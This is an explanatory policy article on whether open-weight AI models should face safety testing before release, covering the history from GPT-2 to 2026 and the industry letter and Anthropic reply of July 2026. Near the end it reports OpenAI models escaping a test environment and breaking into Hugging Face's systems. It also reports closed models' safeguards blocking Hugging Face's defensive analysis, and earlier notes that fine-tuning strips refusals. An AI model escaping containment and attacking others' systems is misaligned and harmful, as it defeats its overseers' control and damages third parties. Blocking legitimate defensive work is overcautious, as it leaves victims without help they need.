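# Testing Open-Weight AI Models Before Release: The Dispute Over Openness and Capability

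## What are open weights, and what would testing before release involve?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, change and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers and let others use the models through an app or a paid interface. Companies, researchers and legislators disagree over whether developers of the most capable open-weight models should have to test them for safety before releasing them.

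A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's output. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight language model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, so running the model requires owning or renting many data-centre chips. Much smaller models can run on a laptop. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The finished file can then be copied for almost nothing.

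### What a downloader can do

When someone uses a closed model, every request goes through the company's machines, and the company decides which version of the model they get, at what price and under what rules. Someone who has the weights can run the model without going through the company or being bound by those decisions.

People who download the weights can inspect the model, which means watching the numbers inside it as it runs as well as reading its output. Nobody has labelled these numbers, which limits what they reveal, but outside researchers can still use them to look for flaws that the developer missed. People can also run the model privately, so that a hospital, for example, need not send patient records to another firm. They can copy it and pass it on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new data to add a skill or change its behaviour.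 Bengio and colleagues mention adaptations for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking.

Open models can be fine-tuned, and so can some closed ones, whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains a custom version on its own machines, so it can refuse the job. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without going through the developer.

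### Open weights, open source and the steps between

People often call these models "open source", but most of them are not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI based on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To grant those freedoms, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully or practically share, but must still describe it. Llama does not meet the definition, in part because Meta restricts its use by licence and does not publish the training code.

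Bengio and colleagues arrange the possibilities in seven levels. The table lists them in the same order, and the last column adds the distinction that matters most for safety.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Yes |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Yes |
| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Yes |
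| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Also order a custom version | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | No |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | No |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | No |

Examples include the image generator Midjourney v7 for hosted access, Claude 4 for access through a programming interface, GPT-5 for fine-tuning, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 for open weights. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, comes with data and code but also restrictions on use.

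The Open Source Initiative does not consider a model open source if its weights are published but its training data is secret. For anyone worried about misuse, however, such a model is in the same position as a fully open one, because the weights are what a person needs to run the model and nobody can take them back. A licence that forbids harmful use gives the developer grounds to sue, but it does not stop the model from running.

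### Which safeguards outlast publication

A developer that keeps its model's weights private has several layers of protection, most of them outside the model. It trains the model to refuse certain requests. It can also filter what users ask and what the model answers, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, check identities and ban offenders. When somebody finds a way around these measures, the developer can change the filters or the model for every user that same day. As a last resort, it can switch the service off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) says that a developer can update, monitor, revoke access to and shut down a model only until its weights become public.

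A few protections remain in the weights after release, even though the developer no longer controls them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a freshly downloaded model still declines to help with a nerve agent, but fine-tuning can remove these refusals, often with little effort. Gaps in the model's knowledge also remain. If the developer removed hazardous biology texts from the training data, the model never learned them, and clever prompting cannot draw them out. Bengio and colleagues report that this kind of filtering can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A user who can find the missing material may still be able to train the model on it.

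Filters are less effective because, even if the developer publishes a filtering program with the weights, it is separate software that the downloader can leave out. The developer can't monitor or ban anyone who runs a private copy. Some monitoring and bans remain possible when a customer rents an open model from a cloud company that chooses to monitor use, but that customer can go elsewhere. The developer may also release a repaired version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

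Withdrawing a released model is the hardest of all. Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites for sharing models and code, can delete a model from their pages. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

Few people dispute these facts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Three days earlier, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restricting such models, had conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter adds, fairly, that closed models are not safe by default. Attackers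 get past their safeguards too, and anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same access as someone who downloaded an open model's. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it after launch and correct mistakes, so testing before launch is one of several chances to catch a problem. For an open-weight model, testing before release is close to the only chance. The developer can extend that chance through a staged release, giving access first to selected testers, then to the public through a hosted service, and publishing the weights only after that. The developer can still fix problems found in the earlier stages, but cannot undo the publication of the weights.

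### What testers look for

Pre-release testing means measuring a model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour before the public can download its weights or use it as a service. Testers may give the model automated tasks, ask experts to try to get harmful help from it, or run trials comparing people who use the model with people who don't. For an open-weight model, they must also consider what it could do after someone fine-tunes it, which makes testing considerably harder.

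Testers mainly look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological weapons or escape from human control. This definition excludes rude answers, factual errors and most other everyday harms that people associate with chatbots.

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability above which some duty applies. Many large developers already have thresholds in their safety policies, written as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can help a novice make a weapon to a specified degree, then the company will add certain protections or hold the model back. A legislature could use a threshold to decide either which models must be tested or which test results count as failing.

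Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools pose. For example, a new open-weight model might be able to explain how to find a certain kind of software flaw. The release adds little risk if a model that people downloaded last year explains it equally well, but it may add a lot if only a closed, carefully monitored model could do so before. The new model's test score would be the same in both cases, so assessing marginal risk also requires comparing the model with what is already available.

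Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, complicates the comparison because it can pass on some of a strong closed model's ability to a weaker model without access to the closed model's weights. Microsoft and its co-signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique in their July 2026 letter. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he believes lets Chinese developers come within months of the American frontier.

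Passing a test would mean only that competent people looked for a dangerous capability and did not find one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

### Four policies that are easy to confuse

On July 22 the news site Axios published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Two days later OpenAI's name was on the industry letter defending open weights, and on July 27 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. Some of this confusion comes from treating four separate policies as one.

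**A ban on open weights** would forbid developers to publish the weights of any model, or of any model above a certain size, regardless of its capabilities. The signatories of the July 2026 letter and Amodei both oppose a ban, and Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

**A ban on models from one country** depends on where a model comes from. Fortune (2026) described a potential American ban on Chinese models, which industry leaders including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang opposed. The version Amodei discusses would stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models but leave the weights on the internet for everyone else. He objects that it does nothing about misuse, since the people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His objection seems sound regarding misuse, but it does not address other reasons for such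 a ban, such as distrust of foreign software in sensitive systems.

**Mandatory testing with power to block** applies to open and closed models alike, and lets a government stop the release of a model that fails. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026, using aviation safety as its model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse a deployment. For an open-weight model, only blocking would be useful, because the release can't be reversed. Congress has considered several versions of the idea. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a draft by Senate negotiators, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three further proposals under consideration in early December. One of them, the MONITOR Act, amounts to licensing,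 because no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The difference matters when the regulator is slow, because under licensing the release must wait for a decision.

**Mandatory testing with publication only** requires developers to have their models tested and to disclose the results, but leaves the decision to release with them. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 comes closest to this policy. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, would evaluate each frontier model before release, and developers would publish redacted reports on their own risk assessments. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore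 bind only as far as CAISI could keep up. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts the agency's budget at $15 million and considers that too small for systematic assessment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, which are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are the enacted laws closest to this policy, though disclosure is a lighter duty than a government test.

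Publishing test results does less for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a closed model gets a bad result, customers, journalists and courts can press the company to repair the service after launch. A bad result for an open-weight model can warn defenders and expose the developer to lawsuits, but the developer can't repair the copies already on thousands of hard drives.

OpenAI signed the July letter seven weeks after it had proposed compulsory evaluation. These positions are consistent, since one can oppose a ban on open weights and still favour testing. The letter's signatories warn against "premature restrictions on open models", which could mean a ban, a testing rule with a veto, or both.

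A testing requirement can still have the effect of a ban. Suppose a law sets a low threshold for which models must be tested, and passes a model only if its safeguards hold up against someone who has the weights. Hardly any open-weight model above the threshold would pass, even though the law's text treated open and closed models identically. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear a similar outcome; Axios reports their charge that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Amodei answers that testing should establish whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it, with nothing decided in advance. But the results would depend on the pass mark, which someone has to set before testing begins.

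## How did the argument move from openness to capability?

In 2019, AI developers first argued publicly over whether to publish a language model's weights. The models they argued about up to 2024 are long obsolete, but the present dispute took its terms from those arguments. Everyone involved needed a way to identify the models worth worrying about. Over seven years, they tried judging models by whether their weights were public, by size, by country of origin and by capability.

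### 2019 to 2022: going by size

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), co-written by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, explains that the company feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

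Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many weights as the full GPT-2. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI staged the release by size because larger models tend to write more coherently, so it could use what it learned from each release when deciding about the next.

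Size was only a proxy for what worried OpenAI, a model's ability to write convincing text cheaply. In its February announcement, OpenAI had already urged governments to measure how the capabilities of such systems were advancing. Its partners at Cornell University studied how susceptible people were to generated disinformation and found diminishing returns to larger models. The idea of judging models by capability is therefore as old as the dispute, but OpenAI never named a level of capability at which it would refuse to publish.

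Solaiman and colleagues watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found no large-scale misuse of GPT-2, though some people with limited technical understanding talked about misusing it. They warned that they could not see what state-backed groups were doing. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Other developers had released larger models by November, and OpenAI finished its staged release mainly to give the field a complete example of one.

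The GPT-2 case is weak evidence that warnings of this kind are overblown, because the model was not very capable. By OpenAI's account, it took a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a narrower criticism that has held up better. It argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

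One answer to that criticism was to let outsiders do the checking. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, decide who should get early access to a model, since auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing their access if they reported something unflattering. The proposal was an early version of pre-release testing.

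A staged release also requires the developer to keep the weights private until the last stage. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version first. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman (2023) in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

### 2023: LLaMA and the two camps

The same thing happened to Meta on a larger scale. In February 2023, it offered approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters. Within days, someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

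LLaMA also made size a worse guide to capability. According to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history of these models, the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on many benchmarks. A threshold of, say, 100 billion weights would have covered GPT-3 but not the smaller model that outperformed it.

In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, demanding to know how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA had poor safeguards, but not that it had a dangerous capability, since any fraudster can write such a note unaided. The senators seem to have recognized more than one possible criterion for withholding a model,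 because they asked whether Meta had guidelines for withholding one that was "highly capable of performing particular tasks", or that had a certain number of parameters. They also granted that open access helps outsiders find and fix flaws and keeps a few companies from dominating the field.

Meta responded to the leak by becoming more open. It released Llama 2 that July under a licence that let businesses use it unless they had more than 700 million monthly users.

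Two texts from 2023 set out the positions that people still hold. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) conceded that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far. They argued that this might stop being true for some models likely to appear soon, and that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially". They reasoned that programmers can usually fix a bug in an open-source program and users can install the repair, whereas flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix. The developer also cannot control what people do with published copies of a model.

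Seger and colleagues wrote "highly capable" where others were writing "frontier", a term that covers different models as better ones come out. A model that could help someone build a weapon keeps that ability after a better model appears, but a rule limited to the newest models would eventually stop covering it. Seger and colleagues wanted a fixed level of ability, which might rise only as society's defences improved. They did not say where the level lay, and they expressly did not claim that any existing model had reached it.

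Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* had 1,821 signatories, including Yann LeCun of Meta, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They conceded that people can abuse open models, but said the same is true of proprietary ones. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and held that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They thought it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that tight proprietary control was the only protection against society-wide harm. They also feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power.

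The two texts disagree less than their reputations suggest. Seger and colleagues wanted staged releases, access for outside researchers and democratic oversight of the companies, and they wrote at length about the danger of corporate control. They did not hold the view that Mozilla's signatories attacked. The signatories did not discuss whether to publish a model that could help make a weapon, and they acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release open models.

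The two sides disagree about whether scrutiny keeps making models safer as the models become more capable. The signatories generalised from earlier technologies, while Seger and colleagues predicted that the pattern would not continue. Nobody could settle this in 2023 by pointing to a model, because Seger and colleagues said the models that worried them did not exist yet.

### 2024: Washington measures, California counts

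In 2024 Zuckerberg published the open camp's best-known statement, the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that openness frees developers from dependence on one supplier and also serves Meta's interests. His safety argument, in Scott Logic's summary, was that powerful AI should be spread around instead of centralised. This reverses Seger and colleagues' reasoning, because if the danger is that one company or government monopolises a powerful model, the reason to publish a model gets stronger as the model gets more powerful.

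President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, defined the models of concern as those that had at least tens of billions of parameters and dangerous abilities, such as substantially lowering the barrier to making a biological weapon. The order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on such models whose weights were public. The NTIA received 332 public comments. In March 2024, while it was collecting them, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models.

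NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems", but to collect evidence, if necessary by compelling audits, and to set thresholds of concern. If a model crossed a threshold and its added risks substantially outweighed its added benefits, the government could restrict access to it or impose other measures.

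NTIA also explained why size was an inadequate criterion. Llama 3 8B did not exist when Biden signed the order, and its 8 billion parameters were too few to meet the order's definition. But it outperformed Llama 2 70B, which was large enough, on a number of benchmarks. The definition had gone out of date in less than a year. NTIA thought that training computation was still useful for initial screening, but that the government should then look at what models could do.

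NTIA sketched how a capability threshold might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs before a model enables them to make the weapon, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it took a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. NTIA offered this only as an illustration, but it bases the threshold on capability, without reference to the model's size.

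NTIA admitted that the approach has a weakness, because evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with the ability in question. A restriction would then come too late for a model whose weights were already public. NTIA listed pre-release licensing as a possible intervention but did not recommend it for the models available at the time.

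California's legislators did not wait for such evidence. SB 1047, a bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or that could be expected to perform as well as such a model on common benchmarks. The threshold matched the one in Biden's order, as the law blog Inside Global Tech noted. To spare small companies, legislators later limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which meant that a cheaper model could be exempt however well it performed.

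Open models became the centre of the fight over the bill, although its text did not single them out. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that, under the version it describes, a developer might have had to certify that modified copies of its model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta could not promise that because anyone can fine-tune Llama to remove its refusals, so it might have had to keep the weights private to comply. Some supporters of the bill thought it should work this way.

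Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024 to oppose the bill. She predicted that developers who were liable for other people's misuse would stop publishing weights, and cited NTIA's report of the week before. The citation was fair but incomplete, because NTIA had also been willing to compel audits. She also objected that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. She seems to have been mistaken about this, since California Assembly staff explained that the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers themselves controlled.

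Wiener amended the bill eight days later. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, whose organisation supported the bill, lists the changes. Nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would count as its developer, which protected people who download models. The original developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This helped companies like Meta, but left them exposed in the most important case, where a published model had given an attacker a new capability.

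Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open models. He objected to a threshold based on cost and computation, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But as well as a system's abilities, he wanted a law to consider whether it operates in a high-risk setting or handles sensitive data, which the developer of an open-weight model generally cannot know.

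### 2025: where a model comes from

The argument changed again when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. According to Scott Logic, R1 matched o1, OpenAI's step-by-step reasoning model, on reasoning benchmarks and cost customers about a thirtieth as much. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether leading AI would keep needing so many chips.

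The disputes of 2023 and 2024 had centred on Meta, a company that American legislators could regulate. Neither California nor the federal government could order DeepSeek to keep its weights private. If SB 1047 had become law and led Meta to stop publishing its weights, Californians could still have downloaded DeepSeek's R1.

R1 also showed that the same people can welcome one use of fine-tuning and be alarmed by another. DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese content rules, so it avoided subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The American company Perplexity fine-tuned the published weights to remove or reduce this censorship. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon in much the same way.

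The Trump administration concluded that America should have leading open models. Its *AI Action Plan* (July 2025) argued that they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Open models also let businesses and governments use AI without sending sensitive data to a vendor, and academics need them for rigorous experiments. The government would encourage open models but leave the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

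That passage set no capability level above which its advice would change. The administration now distinguished models mainly by country of origin, and it wanted the world to build on American weights instead of Chinese ones. The idea of a capability threshold lost support, perhaps because a threshold that bound only American developers would seem to help their competitors.

Meta, the most prominent American publisher of weights, was nevertheless growing more careful. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it promised not to release any model it judged to pose a high risk of enabling a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon, unless it could first reduce the risk. In July, a week after the Action Plan, Zuckerberg wrote in a memo on superintelligence that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Its stated reason was now what the models might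 be able to do, whereas a year earlier it had held back some models from Europe because of the rules there, as Lofgren had pointed out in her letter.

### June 2026: GLM-5.2

For a while Washington could treat a model's origin and its ability as separate problems, since the most capable models were American and closed. The two problems merged, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026), when GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic ability, the ability to carry out long tasks independently. GLM-5.2 appeared while the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, given the risks to safety and national security. That same week the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned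 that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

The government was delaying closed American models because of what they could do, while anyone could download a Chinese model that was not far behind. This does not show that GLM-5.2 was dangerous, because Opus 4.8 was not among the models the administration was debating, and a model that is good at long tasks is not necessarily good at breaking into computers. Axios also quotes people who doubted that China had enough advanced chips or data to compete at the frontier, and reports that researchers could already find many of the same software flaws as Mythos without using it.

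The harder problem was having enough time to respond. In 2024 NTIA had advised the government to track the capability lag, the delay before open models match closed ones, because officials would have that long to prepare once a closed model showed a dangerous ability. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put America's lead over China at six to nine months. NTIA's own report, which recommended no restrictions, had taken nine months from executive order to publication.

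### Where openness still decides

Capability has only partly replaced openness as the question in dispute. Seger and colleagues, NTIA and Meta started from very different positions, but all came to use capability to identify the models that need attention. The industry letter of July 2026, which appeared a month after GLM-5.2, was still about open weights as such, while Anthropic's reply was about dangerous capabilities.

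Openness matters again once a model is found to have a dangerous ability. Suppose two models score the same on a test of how much they help a novice make a pathogen. Only the developer of the closed model can rely on its safeguards after release, which is why Seger and colleagues wanted risk assessments to cover what a model could become after modification. The same score can therefore justify different decisions. Ignoring this difference would understate the risk from open models, but accounting for it would mean treating them more strictly, which their defenders object to.

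The benefits of running a model privately also depend on openness, regardless of the model's score on a hacking test. Such a test can't settle Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power either, because his argument is about who has the capability and the test measures only how capable a model is.

Openness also limits what a government can do about a foreign model. American regulators could require a Chinese company to submit its hosted service for testing before selling it to Americans, but they have no similar control over a model file that people have already copied.

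## What do the two sides say now, and where do they disagree?

The current exchange took place over eleven days in July 2026. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) lists three independent rankings that put K3 third, second and, for building web pages, first. Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models.

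CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's cyber abilities on July 23, four days before the model's weights were due. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that they found the model performed significantly below other frontier models. That is a fairly reassuring result for one dangerous capability. Neither the industry letter published the next day nor the main text of Dario Amodei's reply mentions the evaluation.

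By then people were arguing about a ban. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) had reported on July 20 that some officials wanted to revive measures that others had blocked the year before. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. It had also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Two security agencies had considered a public warning. Each measure would have made the models riskier or harder for American companies to use.

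The report's unnamed sources did not all expect a ban. One described slower pressure through procurement rules and public campaigns, and another expected officials to publicise possible backdoors and encourage American open models. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over the July accusations. Congress was considering narrower bills to keep Chinese models, and software built on them, out of federal agencies and the Defense Department.

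### The letter and Anthropic's reply

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said early on that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). On July 24 he shared the industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on X. It was his first post there, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026).

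The letter had 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but had done so by the end of the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2. Many of them, such as Uber, Comcast and Pinterest, are better known for using AI than for developing it. Anthropic did not sign, nor did Thinking Machines, a start-up whose position lies between the two sides.

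Most of the letter on Microsoft's site is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights give more organisations affordable access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also argue that openness improves security. They ask policymakers for computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and evaluation tools, and urge them to be sparing with restrictions on open models.

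Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27 and accepted most of the economic case, though he thought open weights strengthened competition "at least for some use cases". Both sides oppose a ban, see public value in open models and agree that nobody can recall published weights. Both also propose "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address illicit distillation.

Much of Amodei's reply concerns issues other than open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. He points out that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. To counter this, he wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Open weights matter to his second concern, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks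 or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. To address this, he wants compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

### Does openness make safeguards easier to develop?

The signatories say that published weights let a broad community examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Amodei does not accept that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He is rejecting a stronger claim than the signatories made, because "necessarily" is his word and they wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". The signatories argue most forcefully against a prohibition, which Amodei does not want either.

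Part of the disagreement comes from the word "develop", which covers both discovering a safeguard that works and getting it into the models people are running. Access to weights helps researchers discover safeguards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can modify and study open models more freely. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Artzi, a Cornell professor, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. But publishing the weights makes it harder to get a new safeguard into use, because the developer can't update other people's copies. The signatories could therefore be right about discovering safeguards even if Amodei is right about installing them.

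According to Tom's Hardware, Huang thinks AI companies should make powerful models available to everyone and then make them more secure through rapid testing and fixes. He overlooks that users have to install the fixes, so this works only for those who want them.

According to Fortune (2026), he also called the fear of Chinese backdoors a "misconception" because people can download the models and customise their guardrails. But people can also remove the guardrails. Running a model on American machines stops it sending data to China, but its output may still be unsafe. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. The finding doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, but a customer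 would want to know about it.

### Does wide access favour defenders?

The signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. This assumes that attackers already have such models. If attackers would first get that ability from the published weights, publication would create the need it is supposed to meet. The argument is much stronger where attackers have another source, such as a stolen model or a closed one whose safeguards they can bypass.

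An incident that same month supports the signatories. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because their developers could not tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. Hugging Face then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, as Uren describes. The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models without the usual restrictions, but weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download them, since closed developers could also give verified defenders special access, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for selected security firms.

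Amodei's counterexample is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case. The signatories do not mention biology, so they and Amodei are partly talking about different weapons. Wide access could favour defenders against one kind of weapon but attackers using the other.

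He wants pre-release testing to settle such questions. Testing could show how much a model helps an attacker, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly a country can make and distribute a vaccine, which testing could not show.

### Should tests be compulsory?

The signatories don't respond to the proposal for mandatory testing, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both published versions of it in June. They favour testing in general and recommend benchmarking, evaluation and red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but they describe testing done by people who already have the weights.

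The signatories ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". On a strict reading, this would rule out blocking any open-weight model before release, because a model that nobody has used has not harmed anyone. On a looser reading, demonstrating a dangerous ability in a laboratory would be enough to justify blocking a release. The signatories don't say which they mean, and a coalition that included both OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz may not have had a common view. They also warn against "premature" restrictions without saying when a restriction would stop being premature.

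The main text of Amodei's reply does not say who would run the tests, what the pass mark would be or what would happen to an open-weight model that failed. He does not repeat the part of Anthropic's June proposal that open developers have most reason to fear, which would give the government power to block a model. He does say that testing would have to be global to work.

He also calls compulsory testing "close to a consensus", citing recent moves by the Trump administration and proposals from industry. This was optimistic, because the testing framework the White House settled on in August is voluntary and covers closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models after release.

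### OpenAI signs the letter and asks for rules

On July 22, before OpenAI signed the letter, a company spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open-weight models showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, but were not an argument against openness. The next day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked repeatedly about a ban. He replied that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

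On September 9 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should cover the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers nowhere near the frontier. He added that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

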